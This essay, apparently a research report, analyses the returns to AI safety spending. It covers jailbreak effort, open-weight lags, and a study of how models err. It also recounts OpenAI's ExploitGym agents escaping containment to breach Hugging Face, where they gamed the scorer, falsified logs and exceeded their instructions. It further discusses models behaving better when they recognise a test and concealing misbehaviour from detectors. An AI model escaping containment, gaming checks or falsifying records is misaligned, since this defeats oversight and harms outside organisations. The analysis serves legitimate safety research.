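AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, measures the effort needed to defeat safeguards. AISI's experts took 10 minutes to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse, using a jailbreak that was already public. For another model, released six months later, they took more than seven hours and had to invent a new jailbreak. The time needed rose roughly fortyfold, but the testers had by then found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested.

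An invented example connects the two measures. Suppose that a tester is equally likely to succeed in any minute he spends trying, and needs T hours on average. His chance of success within t hours is

F(t) = 1 − exp(−t/T).

These are the results if T is 10 minutes for an old safeguard and seven hours for a new one:

| Time the tester may spend | Success against old safeguard | Success against new safeguard |
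|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10% | 0.2% |
| 1 hour | 99.8% | 13% |
| 8 hours | nearly 100% | 68% |
| 40 hours | nearly 100% | 99.7% |

Tests of the same safeguard would correctly show a huge improvement if each tester had an hour, and almost none if each had a working week. Measuring the effort needed to defeat the safeguard is more useful for estimating the harm prevented, because attackers decide how long to keep trying. A success rate at fixed effort applies only to attackers who make that much effort, though it is quick to measure and useful for catching a new version that is worse than the last.

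To get from effort to harm, an analyst also needs to know how many misusers would make the effort. Suppose the number willing to spend at least E hours is proportional to E^(−k), and that each does the same harm. If k is 0.5, a fortyfold increase in the effort required stops 84 percent of them. If k is 0.1, because most misusers are very persistent, it stops only 31 percent. The elasticity of risk is then

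ε = k × g,

where g is the percentage rise in required effort from one percent more spending on safeguards. If one percent more spending raised the required effort by two percent, the elasticity would be 1 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

There is no reliable estimate of k or g. AISI reports effort but not what the companies spent. It is also hard to infer how long a novice would need from an expert's seven hours, although AISI expects a novice would take far longer. The fortyfold figure compares only two unnamed models, which may come from different companies.

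AISI offers one clue about g. Across the models in a public attack competition, differences in general ability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance to attack. AISI attributes resistance mostly to the effort and money that companies put into safeguards. General progress in AI therefore seems to have improved safeguards much less than new technology improved airline safety.

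Progress has also been narrow. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for FAR.AI, Davies (2025), who works on AISI's tests, said that his team took about five hours to defeat one model's safeguards on biological requests but about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. He also said that his team's attacks had become more sophisticated each time defenders improved. If the testers were more skilled by the time they faced the later model, the fortyfold figure understates how much the safeguards improved. But if real attackers learn at the same rate, their added skill has already offset part of that improvement.

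### Moving to another model

An attacker needs only one model that is good enough for his purpose, so he can choose whichever of those takes the least effort to misuse. Timm and colleagues estimated that finding a universal jailbreak with their tools would cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the study, puts the cost for the two strongest models at more than $14,000, if a universal jailbreak exists at all. Doubling that cost would not prevent a crime that Grok 4.5 could help with equally well. Protecting only one route on a railway has the same weakness, but here the routes belong to competing companies.

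FAR.AI expects an attacker to try several models after a refusal, but it tested models and did not follow any attackers. AI companies' reports provide a few cases. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts belonging to Stop News, a Russian propaganda operation whose accounts it had already banned the year before, which shows that a banned group can come back. It also banned Chinese-speaking users who had sought help with phishing and had asked ChatGPT what more they could automate with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. These users were interested in a second model, but their question doesn't show that the ban made them switch. Companies also see only the misusers they catch, and usually lose sight of them after a ban, so these cases can't show what share give up.

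Safeguards are easiest to get around in open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. According to AISI, users can cheaply remove the refusals trained into the model and switch off any filters. The developer can't fix a weakness in copies that other people already have, or ban anyone from using them. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may help, because the model can't reproduce information it wasn't trained on, but AISI says it is unclear how well this works in practice.

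Open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general ability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and was slightly wider than in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months in October 2026.

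Suppose a new AI capability lets misusers do 10 units of harm a month, and society needs 12 months from the capability's first appearance to protect itself. Without safeguards, misusers do 120 units of harm. If the closed model has perfect safeguards but an open-weight model catches up after four months, misusers do 80 units, so the safeguards prevent a third of the harm. The company could spend ten times as much on its filters and the harm would still be 80 units. With a lag of six and a half months, the safeguards prevent 54 percent. The lag therefore sets the floor of the dose-response curve, as hidden cracks did for aircraft inspections.

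The benefit also depends on how people use the time. If society starts protecting itself only when the open-weight model appears, misusers still get their 12 months and the safeguards only postpone the harm. AISI calls the period between when defenders learn of a capability and when misusers can use it an "adaptation buffer", and suggests using it to strengthen regulation and society's resilience. Each more capable closed model starts a new buffer, so safeguards could keep preventing some harm even if the lag never gets longer.

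The delay may be longer than four months. AISI, which put the gap at four to eight months in late 2025, suggests that developers who are behind may focus more on popular tests, which would make their models look closer to the best than they are. But people who misuse AI don't always need the best model. If last year's open-weight model can already write a convincing fraudulent email, this year's closed model prevents little fraud by refusing to write one.

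### Why many misusers may give up anyway

Many people who misuse AI may lack the skill or patience to look for a way around a safeguard. Dutch joyriders gave up on cars with immobilisers more readily than professional thieves did, and most people who ask a model for something harmful are probably more like joyriders. A safeguard that an expert can defeat in seven hours may stop them as well as a perfect one would.

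Someone who gets an answer past the safeguards may still be unable to cause serious harm. OpenAI assumes that a person trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated help with problems specific to their experiments, so frequent refusals and bans would slow them down even if some requests got through. They would also need materials and a laboratory, which no model can supply. For major cyberattacks, OpenAI argues that even criminal groups and medium-sized states still lack some of the necessary skill, staff, equipment and money.

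But models weaken some of these barriers. AISI found that among people without scientific training, those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions for a virus experiment as those who used only the internet. If 10 percent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 34 percent of the AI group would have. Writing instructions is much easier than carrying them out, but a barrier that stopped most amateurs in 2020 may stop fewer now.

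Fear of detection should matter more when safeguards take more attempts to defeat. Suppose each failed attempt carries a 5 percent chance that the company identifies the user and reports him to the police. The chance that he has been reported is about 10 percent after two failures and 87 percent after 40. Requiring more attempts therefore deters people who are willing to spend the time but don't want to go to prison. This could make the return to safeguards higher than we would estimate from success rates, but it doesn't deter anyone who can run an open-weight model at home, where no company sees the failed attempts.

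These arguments are plausible for the average misuser but less reassuring about the most dangerous ones. A state or a well-funded group can hire experts, buy computers and wait a few months.

### Can defenders use up the software flaws?

Hackers depend on flaws in software, and repairing a flaw removes it for every attacker, whichever AI model they use or switch to. If programs contained a fixed number of flaws, each repair would leave fewer to find.

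Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter tested this idea in *Milk or Wine* (2006), using seven and a half years of records from OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual emphasis on security. Of the flaws reported in that time, 62 percent had been in the software since before the study began, and the other 38 percent arrived with new code. Reports of the old flaws became less frequent, which suggests that repair was using them up, although it could also mean that fewer people were looking. The process was slow, since the median old flaw lasted at least 2.6 years after the study began.

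New code limits how much repairs can reduce the number of flaws in a program. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, defenders remove a fifth of the remaining flaws each year, and programmers add 100 new ones. The total eventually settles at 500, where defenders remove as many flaws each year as programmers add. If AI helps defenders remove three-fifths a year, the total settles at about 167. Attackers would then have far fewer flaws to choose from, though a single flaw may still be enough for an attack.

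AI systems have begun to find and repair software flaws. In a two-year contest that the American defence research agency DARPA ended in August 2025, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, and repaired 43 of them. In OpenAI's 2026 tests, Astra found and exploited two previously unreported flaws in widely used software, which the company began disclosing to the software's maintainers. Neither result shows that the total number of flaws is falling.

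The same ability helps attackers. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI judged that models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at attacking well-protected targets without human help, and that broad access therefore did more good than harm. By September it had concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to include more defenders later.

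Restricting access in this way gives defenders a head start until open-weight models catch up. If defenders with such a model removed three-fifths of existing flaws a year, a lead of six and a half months would let them remove about two-fifths. A short lead may help more against hacking than against biological weapons, because programmers can repair a flaw in days while a new vaccine takes months at best. But a repair protects only the computers that install it. A hospital that keeps running the old version remains exposed, and attackers can study the published repair to learn where the flaw was.

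## Do misaligned AI systems fail like machines or like opponents?

Unlike someone who asks an AI model for help with a crime, a misaligned system may have no purpose, and any purpose it does have came from training. Researchers disagree about whether such a system would look for gaps in its developers' defences, as a burglar does, or fail unpredictably, as a worn machine does. The answer affects how useful estimates from accident prevention are for judging efforts to prevent harm from misaligned systems.

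### Three tests

One test is whether misbehaviour moves to where defences are weak, as some car theft did when immobilisers arrived. If developers block one kind of misbehaviour and another takes its place, counting the blocked cases overstates the benefit.

A misaligned AI system also resembles an opponent more than a machine if it changes its behaviour when it thinks someone is observing it, as a thief does. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results overstate its safety in ordinary use.

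It also matters whether the misbehaviour grows more effective as the system becomes more capable. If an AI system's failures are mostly mistakes, general progress should reduce them, as better engines made flying safer. But if they come from pursuing the wrong goal, progress could make them worse, just as more skill lets a burglar steal more.

A system can meet these tests without intending anything, as bacteria do when they become resistant to a drug. An analyst therefore also needs to know whether the response came from selection, which acts over many rounds of training, or from an adaptive adversary, which can change its plan in the middle of a task.

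### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure is more common. Their work came out of a research programme run by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. They gave models the same task many times and checked whether the mistakes were consistent, as one would expect from a system with the wrong goal, or differed from one attempt to the next. They split the error in two:

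error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average result and the target. Variance is the average squared distance of individual results from their own average. Suppose an AI system should set a pump to 100 litres a minute, and an engineer gives three systems this instruction many times:

| System | Settings it chooses | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
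| A | Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| B | 90 or 110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| C | 98 or 114, equally often | 36 | 64 | 100 | 64% |

The three systems are equally inaccurate, but A behaves as if it were aiming for 110 litres, while B doesn't behave as if it had a target. Hägele and colleagues call the last column "error-incoherence".

The distinction affects the return to protection. Suppose a developer runs three copies of a system on a yes-or-no decision and takes the majority answer. If each copy errs independently one time in ten, the majority is wrong 2.8 percent of the time. If all three share a wrong goal that affects one decision in ten, they fail together and the majority is wrong 10 percent of the time. Backup diesel generators at a reactor have the same weakness when one cause can stop them all.

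Hägele and colleagues measured this benefit with OpenAI's o4-mini model. When they averaged several answers to each question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, up to 32, and the bias stayed the same. They caution that averaging is often impractical for a system that acts in the world, because it can't undo its first attempt and try again.

### What the experiments found

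The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions such as whether the model would object to being disconnected. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

The most consistent result was that the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Longer tasks are usually harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same task, splitting each model's attempts at its median length for that task. The longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate, but variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer ones.

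As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, although the researchers call the second trend noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their ability to aim for the right point improved faster than their ability to follow a steady path to it, so variance made up more of their remaining error.

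Hägele and colleagues predict that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained the system to have. They imagine an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

They make an important exception for badly chosen training objectives. In their account, bias has two parts:

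bias = gap between behaviour and the training objective + gap between the training objective and what the developers intended.

Suppose the pump's gauge reads 10 litres too low, and training rewards the system whenever the gauge shows 100. A perfectly trained system will set the pump to 110 every time. Better training brings the system's behaviour closer to the objective, but the system then more reliably does something its developers didn't want. Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks had no serious mismatch between the objective and what developers wanted. They expect this mismatch to dominate where objectives are poor, and conclude that developers should worry relatively more about reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way nobody intended.

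### Objections to the accident forecast

Critics object that the share of a model's error due to variance doesn't show how large the consistent part of the error is. Suppose the error consists of 50 units of bias² and 50 of variance on short tasks, and 50 units of bias² and 450 of variance on long tasks. The share from variance rises from 50 to 90 percent, but bias², the consistent part, stays the same size. The consistent part may also do more harm per unit. If 99 mistakes in 100 are harmless slips and the other is a deliberate attempt to disable a safeguard, a developer learns little about the danger from the slips.

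The measure also depends on what the analyst records. A burglar who uses a different window each night but always steals the same kind of thing looks random if the analyst records the windows rather than what he stole. Some critics make a similar point about games such as poker, in which the best strategy is partly random. An opponent with a fixed aim may vary his methods to be harder to predict, which is also why the ICAO wants security checks to vary.

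Another objection is that the main result is obvious. People and machines make more mistakes on harder tasks, and there is no particular reason for a wrong goal to show up more often in those tasks, so variance has to account for a larger share of the errors. Comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same task partly answers this objection, because the difficulty was constant and the accuracy was similar. The comparison doesn't explain why the longer attempts varied more, and Hägele and colleagues say they did not investigate the mechanism.

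The most serious gap concerns deception. The researchers needed tasks with a known right answer to calculate bias. A system that answered every test correctly and misbehaved only when it expected to get away with it would show neither bias nor variance on those tasks. One of the researchers replied that a deceptive system fits the framework, since it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers don't want. Such a system would count as biased under the definition, but an experiment can detect the bias only if it includes the situations in which the system misbehaves. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that needing clear targets limits what they can say about hidden goals.

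A different criticism is that "incoherence" groups together failures that need different remedies. An agent (a model that works through a task on its own with software tools) may lose track of an early instruction after hours of work. It may never look for information that would have shown its next step to be dangerous. Or it may have all the information and weigh it badly. Repeating the instruction just before the decision would help only in the first case. To know what a safety measure would achieve, a developer needs these failures counted separately, and nobody appears to have done that with the paper's data.

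The researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and that parts of their online summary overstated what the results imply about systems far more capable than people. They revised the summary, which now describes the relation between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. But one of them defended the general approach, arguing that measured trends predict the behaviour of future systems better than thought experiments do. The same researcher also said that a model with little bias and much variance would be safer, because a wrong goal would be unlikely to persist across copies or from day to day.

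The paper is useful evidence about how 2025 models made mistakes on tasks with well-chosen objectives, and it provides some evidence about the effect of capability. Its experiments did not examine whether misbehaviour reappears elsewhere when developers block it, or whether it changes when a model thinks it is being tested.

### Systems that recognise a test

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They found that models took fewer covert actions when they recognised a test than when they did not. Over one experimental training run at OpenAI, evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. The researchers looked for this awareness in the model's written reasoning, so they would have missed cases where the model recognised a test without writing that down.

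A change of that size can distort a safety estimate. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of tasks it takes to be real and 1 percent of those it recognises as tests. If the share of tests it recognises rises from 2 percent to 20.6 percent, the misbehaviour rate developers measure falls from 9.8 percent to 8.1 percent. The model appears 17 percent safer, although its behaviour in real use hasn't changed. If it recognised 90 percent of tests, the measured rate would be 1.9 percent, less than a fifth of the true rate of 10 percent.

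A model can recognise a test without being hostile. Many tests look artificial, and a more capable model should notice that more often. Training may also reward a model for working out what a grader wants. No correction from aviation allows for this effect, because a crack in an aircraft can't recognise an inspection.

Training a model against a misbehaviour detector can also teach it to conceal misbehaviour, even if the model has no intent to do so and doesn't know the detector exists. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of every 10,000 tasks and the detector catches 90 of those cases. Training penalises those 90, and the model gradually stops producing anything like them. If the 10 undetected cases earn a higher score than honest work would, training makes them more common. The detector then reports almost nothing, because training has removed the misbehaviour it could find and left the rest,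 as an antibiotic leaves resistant bacteria.

A detector that catches 90 percent of a model's misbehaviour may catch very little after the model is trained against it. Developers can keep a second detector out of training and use it only to measure misbehaviour, but each time they change the training because of its results, they slightly favour models that evade it too.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

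Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that an intruder had broken into its systems. The intruder turned out to be a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. Each task requires an agent to attack a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI had turned off its usual cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. The test included 198 tasks (22 percent) that no model had ever solved, and many of these were probably impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

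Weak containment is part of the explanation. The environment had no direct connection to the internet, but agents could reach a shared service that supplied them with software. In May agents in training began using it to leave one another messages, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around the same time. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. In early July the agents' activity crashed the service, and OpenAI then found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI replaced the service, closed the routes it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July.

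The next day agents set up a new message board and got onto the internet through a flaw that OpenAI hadn't known about. They broke into parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and connected it to the breach the following day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises how many signals the company had missed.

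These are familiar failures. Several barriers depended on one shared service, much as both diesels in the reactor example depended on one pass, and people misjudged alarms, as the guards at Y-12 did. Better isolation or a decision to stop the June run might have prevented the intrusion whatever the agents were trying to do. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company is judging the monitor against an incident it already understands.

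### What the agents were trying to do

Weak containment doesn't explain why so many agents kept looking for a way through it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 records of agents' work, including their written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy.

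The investigators found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack. Agents divided the work, and one sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. To get results that might help others, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test. Together the agents reached several goals that the investigators thought even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

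METR found that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The investigators used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak. It classified 97 as wanting the scorer's code or information about it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts. It classified the scorer as the primary motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not check the classifications in detail and say that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI's own report puts more weight on the search for solutions.

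Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the expected answer for any task without solving it. They still cared about OpenAI's scorer because a research paper about ExploitGym had led them to think, wrongly, that it would also read the record of their work and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. They could have had a perfect score by submitting what they had, but instead they put days of effort into defeating a check that didn't exist. The plotters who wrongly thought a nuclear plant's airspace was defended chose to avoid the plant, whereas the agents tried harder when they believed there was a defence.

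This is strong evidence that the behaviour, unlike a crack in a machine, moves to where defences are weak. Agents that couldn't solve a task looked for a way to cheat, and when they expected the scorer to reject the cheat, they looked for a way to fool the scorer. After OpenAI replaced the compromised service, agents found another route within a day or so.

The evidence on observation is more mixed. At least a fifth of the agents in the records showed interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7 percent did falsify some entries, apparently as small trials. The agents also often reasoned about avoiding automated security checks, but very rarely about hiding from people. They stated their plans openly in their written reasoning and made little effort to disguise it.

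OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but Wijk and colleagues found false entries in the records OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different logs or runs. The investigators also can't rule out that they missed subtler tampering.

Many of the agents wrote that the attack was out of bounds but carried on with it. At least one refused to take part, and a few considered alerting a person, but none did. Soon after the breach, a Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. The later investigation partly supports this, since one agent vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access because it considered this manipulation.

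### A consistent failure and a messy one

More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined it. Independent random slips would not have sent so many in the same direction. These agents read the same messages, so one agent's discovery spread to hundreds of others, as videos about Hyundais and Kias spread among thieves. This was mostly bias, as *The Hot Mess of AI* uses the term, and of the kind its researchers had warned about. The agents pursued a high score, which training had rewarded, instead of the honest measurement that OpenAI wanted.

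In the paper's experiments, longer reasoning made errors less consistent. But OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the message board when allowed to reason longer, which gave them more time to arrive at the same forbidden project. These results are compatible, because the paper's tasks had sound objectives and its models couldn't talk to one another, but they show how much the accident forecast depends on those conditions.

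Much of the agents' work was still wasteful and confused. They saw nonexistent patterns in system resets, overwrote one another's work and set off false alarms. Several seem to have crashed their own runs while experimenting. Many joined the attack with no clear idea of how it would help them, and the effort faded when a large group of agents, including the main coordinators, suddenly stopped running on 12 July. Such a disorganized group can still break into a company, as plenty of human criminals have done.

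It is harder to judge from this case whether the behaviour becomes more effective with capability. The unreleased research model supplied about 95 percent of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol about 5 percent, but the reports don't give the number of each that started the test. OpenAI describes the two models as similar in scale. But the agents needed considerable hacking skill to get as far as they did, and a weaker model with the same inclination would have done less harm. One expects an opponent to do more harm as it becomes more capable, which is the reverse of what happened when airlines replaced piston engines with jets.

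### How training selected for it

The agents searched for gaps while they worked, but training had probably selected for the habit of searching. OpenAI reviewed the training of the model that led the attack and found that it had increasingly probed and exploited its surroundings, especially when a tool was missing or broken. In one case, a model had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it and received the reward. Training strengthens whatever behavior is rewarded, including behavior like this that nobody at OpenAI wanted to teach.

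Communication between agents developed in a similar way. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed about the same, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an approved tool, and it thinks they generalised this to unapproved channels.

So the distinction between selection and an adaptive adversary does not always hold. Natural selection has no intentions, but it produced foxes that search along a fence for a hole. Selection may likewise produce an AI system that acts like an adversary within a single task. A developer who fixes one loophole then removes one opportunity but leaves the system's tendency to look for others. Correcting the reward during training acts on that tendency, but only if developers notice the cheating before training ends.

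One of OpenAI's results suggests that the tendency to attack outside systems may be easy to suppress. In preliminary experiments, the company repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in its public products, which tell the model to stay within bounds, and the tendency fell by a factor of more than 100. Instructions would not stop a determined opponent, so the result favours the view that these agents were badly directed. As in any such test, though, the model may have recognised that it was being tested and behaved better than it would elsewhere.

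### Anthropic's test incidents

Anthropic disclosed its own incidents at the end of July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during tests since April. Mythos 5 made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

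Anthropic attributed the breaches to misconfigured tests. If a company asks a model to attack a practice target and accidentally connects it to real ones, the model may do roughly what it was told in the wrong place. That is closer to an industrial accident. Correcting the configuration should remove most of the danger, and there is no reason to expect the failure to reappear elsewhere in response to the fix. At OpenAI, by contrast, agents had instructions to use one specified flaw. They often acknowledged that they were exceeding those instructions, and they found new routes after staff closed the old ones.

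The harm to an outside organisation may be the same in both cases. A count of "AI breaches" that combined them would therefore be a poor basis for estimating the return to containment, just as a count of airline deaths is a poor basis if it combines metal fatigue with bombs.

### Is it sabotage?

Redwood Research holds that current AI systems do misbehave, but that their misbehaviour doesn't amount to coherent sabotage, meaning a sustained effort to undermine the developers for some purpose of the system's own. The Hugging Face incident fits this view fairly well. The agents knowingly broke rules on a large scale, but they did so to get a better score on a test. They didn't try to disable OpenAI's oversight in general, and the investigators found little sign of plans to deceive its staff.

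OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages from other agents together. That combination may be rare, but the company's own account of May and June makes it hard to treat the behaviour as a one-off. Similar conduct had appeared in training, on tasks as ordinary as filling in a spreadsheet.

Those who expect AI systems to become true opponents argue that a system can't complete a project lasting weeks unless it pursues a goal steadily and works around obstacles, and that companies are training systems to do this. One of the *Hot Mess* researchers answers that companies are reducing errors of every kind, which leaves open what the remaining errors will look like. The behavior of the agents at Hugging Face is some evidence for the first argument, since the persistence that makes an agent useful on a hard task also kept these agents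 looking for a way to cheat. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), called the attack "a major warning shot" and suggested that there might not be another.

The investigation's limits affect all of these readings. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company could remove confidential information from their report, although they say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions. They had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found that its analysis contained errors and was too favourable to the agents. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, complained that OpenAI should have allowed the kind of access that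 the National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash.

Because of the agreed scope, Wijk and colleagues also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances. Answering these questions would best distinguish a badly directed machine from an opponent.

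## How would adaptation change estimates of what to spend on AI safety?

A government that has to set a budget for AI safety can't wait for researchers to agree on whether misaligned systems fail like machines or like opponents. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, proposes a way to set one anyway. Jones, an economist at Stanford, supposes that society spends a share x of its GDP on safety every year for ten years, after which AI either causes human extinction or doesn't. The chance of extinction is

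δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × exp(−αNx).

δ₀ is the chance if society spends nothing, which Jones sets at 1 percent. φ is the share of that risk that an unlimited budget could remove. N is the population and α is the effectiveness of each person's contribution. Jones sets αN through a more intuitive number, ξ, which is the share of the removable risk that one year's entire GDP would eliminate:

αN = −T × ln(1 − ξ),

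where T is the ten years. In his baseline, φ and ξ are both 0.5. Spending a tenth of GDP for ten years adds up to one year's GDP, which removes half of the removable half, so the chance of extinction falls from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.

Society should keep spending until the next dollar of lost consumption is worth more than the expected lives it would save. In Jones's equation 6, with his other assumptions filled in, that happens when

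exp(αNx) = αN × φδ₀ × V × (1 − x)².

V is the value of a person's remaining life, about 122 years' worth of consumption. Jones starts with the value American regulators place on a life, about $10 million, or 180 years of an average person's consumption. He subtracts a quarter, because a typical 40-year-old will have lived ten of his remaining forty years before the risk arrives, and discounts the rest by 1 percent a year. The last term accounts for people missing each further dollar more as they give up more consumption. At the baseline, the solution is 15.8 percent of GDP.

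Jones solves the equation 10 million times, treating every φ from 0 to 1 and every ξ from 0 to 0.99 as equally likely and varying the other main inputs. He does not estimate φ or ξ from accident records or any other data. Optimal spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP. It is at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third. Jones told Stanford GSB (2026), his business school, that he couldn't name the right number but that it was far above current spending.

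His model therefore has no accident figure to correct for adaptation, but adaptation affects which values of φ and ξ are plausible. Estimates of what safety is worth can't replace those two numbers. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption each year to avoid existential risk, even if the risk is at the very low end of experts' estimates. But spending that much is justified only if it removes enough of the risk.

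### How a response changes φ and ξ

Displacement lowers φ. Suppose a safety budget can protect the AI systems that account for half the risk but can't reach the rest, such as open-weight models that people run at home. Against malfunctions, φ is 0.5. Against misuse, if half the people the safeguards stop do the same harm with an unprotected model instead, only a quarter of the total risk is removable, so φ is 0.25.

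Extra effort by attackers lowers ξ, because spending a year's GDP removes less of the removable risk. Deterrence can raise either number. If attackers give up before the safeguards alone would have stopped them, ξ rises. If some give up even though they could have used an unprotected model, φ rises, because spending has removed risk that it couldn't remove directly.

| Case | φ | ξ | Optimal share of GDP | Remaining chance of extinction |
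|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Displacement halves φ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 8.3% | 0.89% |
| Deterrence raises φ | 0.75 | 0.5 | 20.2% | 0.44% |
| Extra effort halves ξ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 11.3% | 0.86% |
| Deterrence raises ξ | 0.5 | 0.8 | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Displacement and extra effort halve both | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0% | 1% |

Jones reports the baseline and the case in which ξ is 0.8. He also reports an optimum of 8.3 percent when δ₀ is halved. Halving φ instead gives the same optimum because φ and δ₀ enter the equation only as the product φδ₀. The other figures are new calculations from his equation.

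With φ at 0.5, optimal spending falls to zero when ξ drops to about 0.15. Halving both φ and ξ also brings it to zero, but halving only one leaves it at 8 percent of GDP or more. Jones varies the two separately in his simulations, but an attacker who both switches models and tries harder would lower them together.

The optimal budget can also fall while safety improves, as it does when ξ rises from its baseline to 0.8. The optimal budget peaks at 15.9 percent when ξ is about 0.47. Jones's baseline is almost at that peak, so a large change in ξ in either direction reduces the budget.

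Only part of the risk comes from hazards that adapt to safety measures. If half of it does, and adaptation cancels half the benefit of spending against those hazards, φ falls from 0.5 to 0.375 and optimal spending falls to about 13 percent. Anyone who thinks misaligned systems behave like opponents would attribute a larger share of the risk to hazards that adapt.

The level of spending in these results is less reliable than the comparisons between cases. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years' GDP, but by Jones's figures, eliminating all the removable risk would be worth only about 0.6 years' GDP (half of 1 percent of 122). In the March 2025 version of the paper, he seems to have compared the benefit with the cost of one year's spending instead of ten. If all ten years are counted, the spending figures in the table are right for a risk of 10 percent, but at 1 percent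 they would all be zero. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, so large budgets could still be justified, but only by a higher risk than he assumes.

### What one elasticity leaves out

An elasticity of risk from another industry isn't enough to determine φ and ξ, because many pairs of values fit the same elasticity. Suppose that when society spends 5 percent of GDP, one percent more spending cuts the risk by 0.1 percent. That fits φ = 1 with ξ = 0.18, which means all of the risk is removable but expensive to remove. It also fits φ = 0.25 with ξ = 0.76, which means a quarter of the risk is cheap to remove and the rest is permanent. By Jones's equation, the optimum is 21 percent of GDP for the first pair and 9 percent for the second.

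Jones's formula also limits how large the elasticity can be. If φ is 0.5, the elasticity can't exceed about 0.28 at any level of spending. An elasticity of 1.4, the lower estimate for American hijackings in the 1970s, would require φ to be at least 0.94. Anyone who used 1.4 in the model would be assuming that spending could eliminate almost all AI risk.

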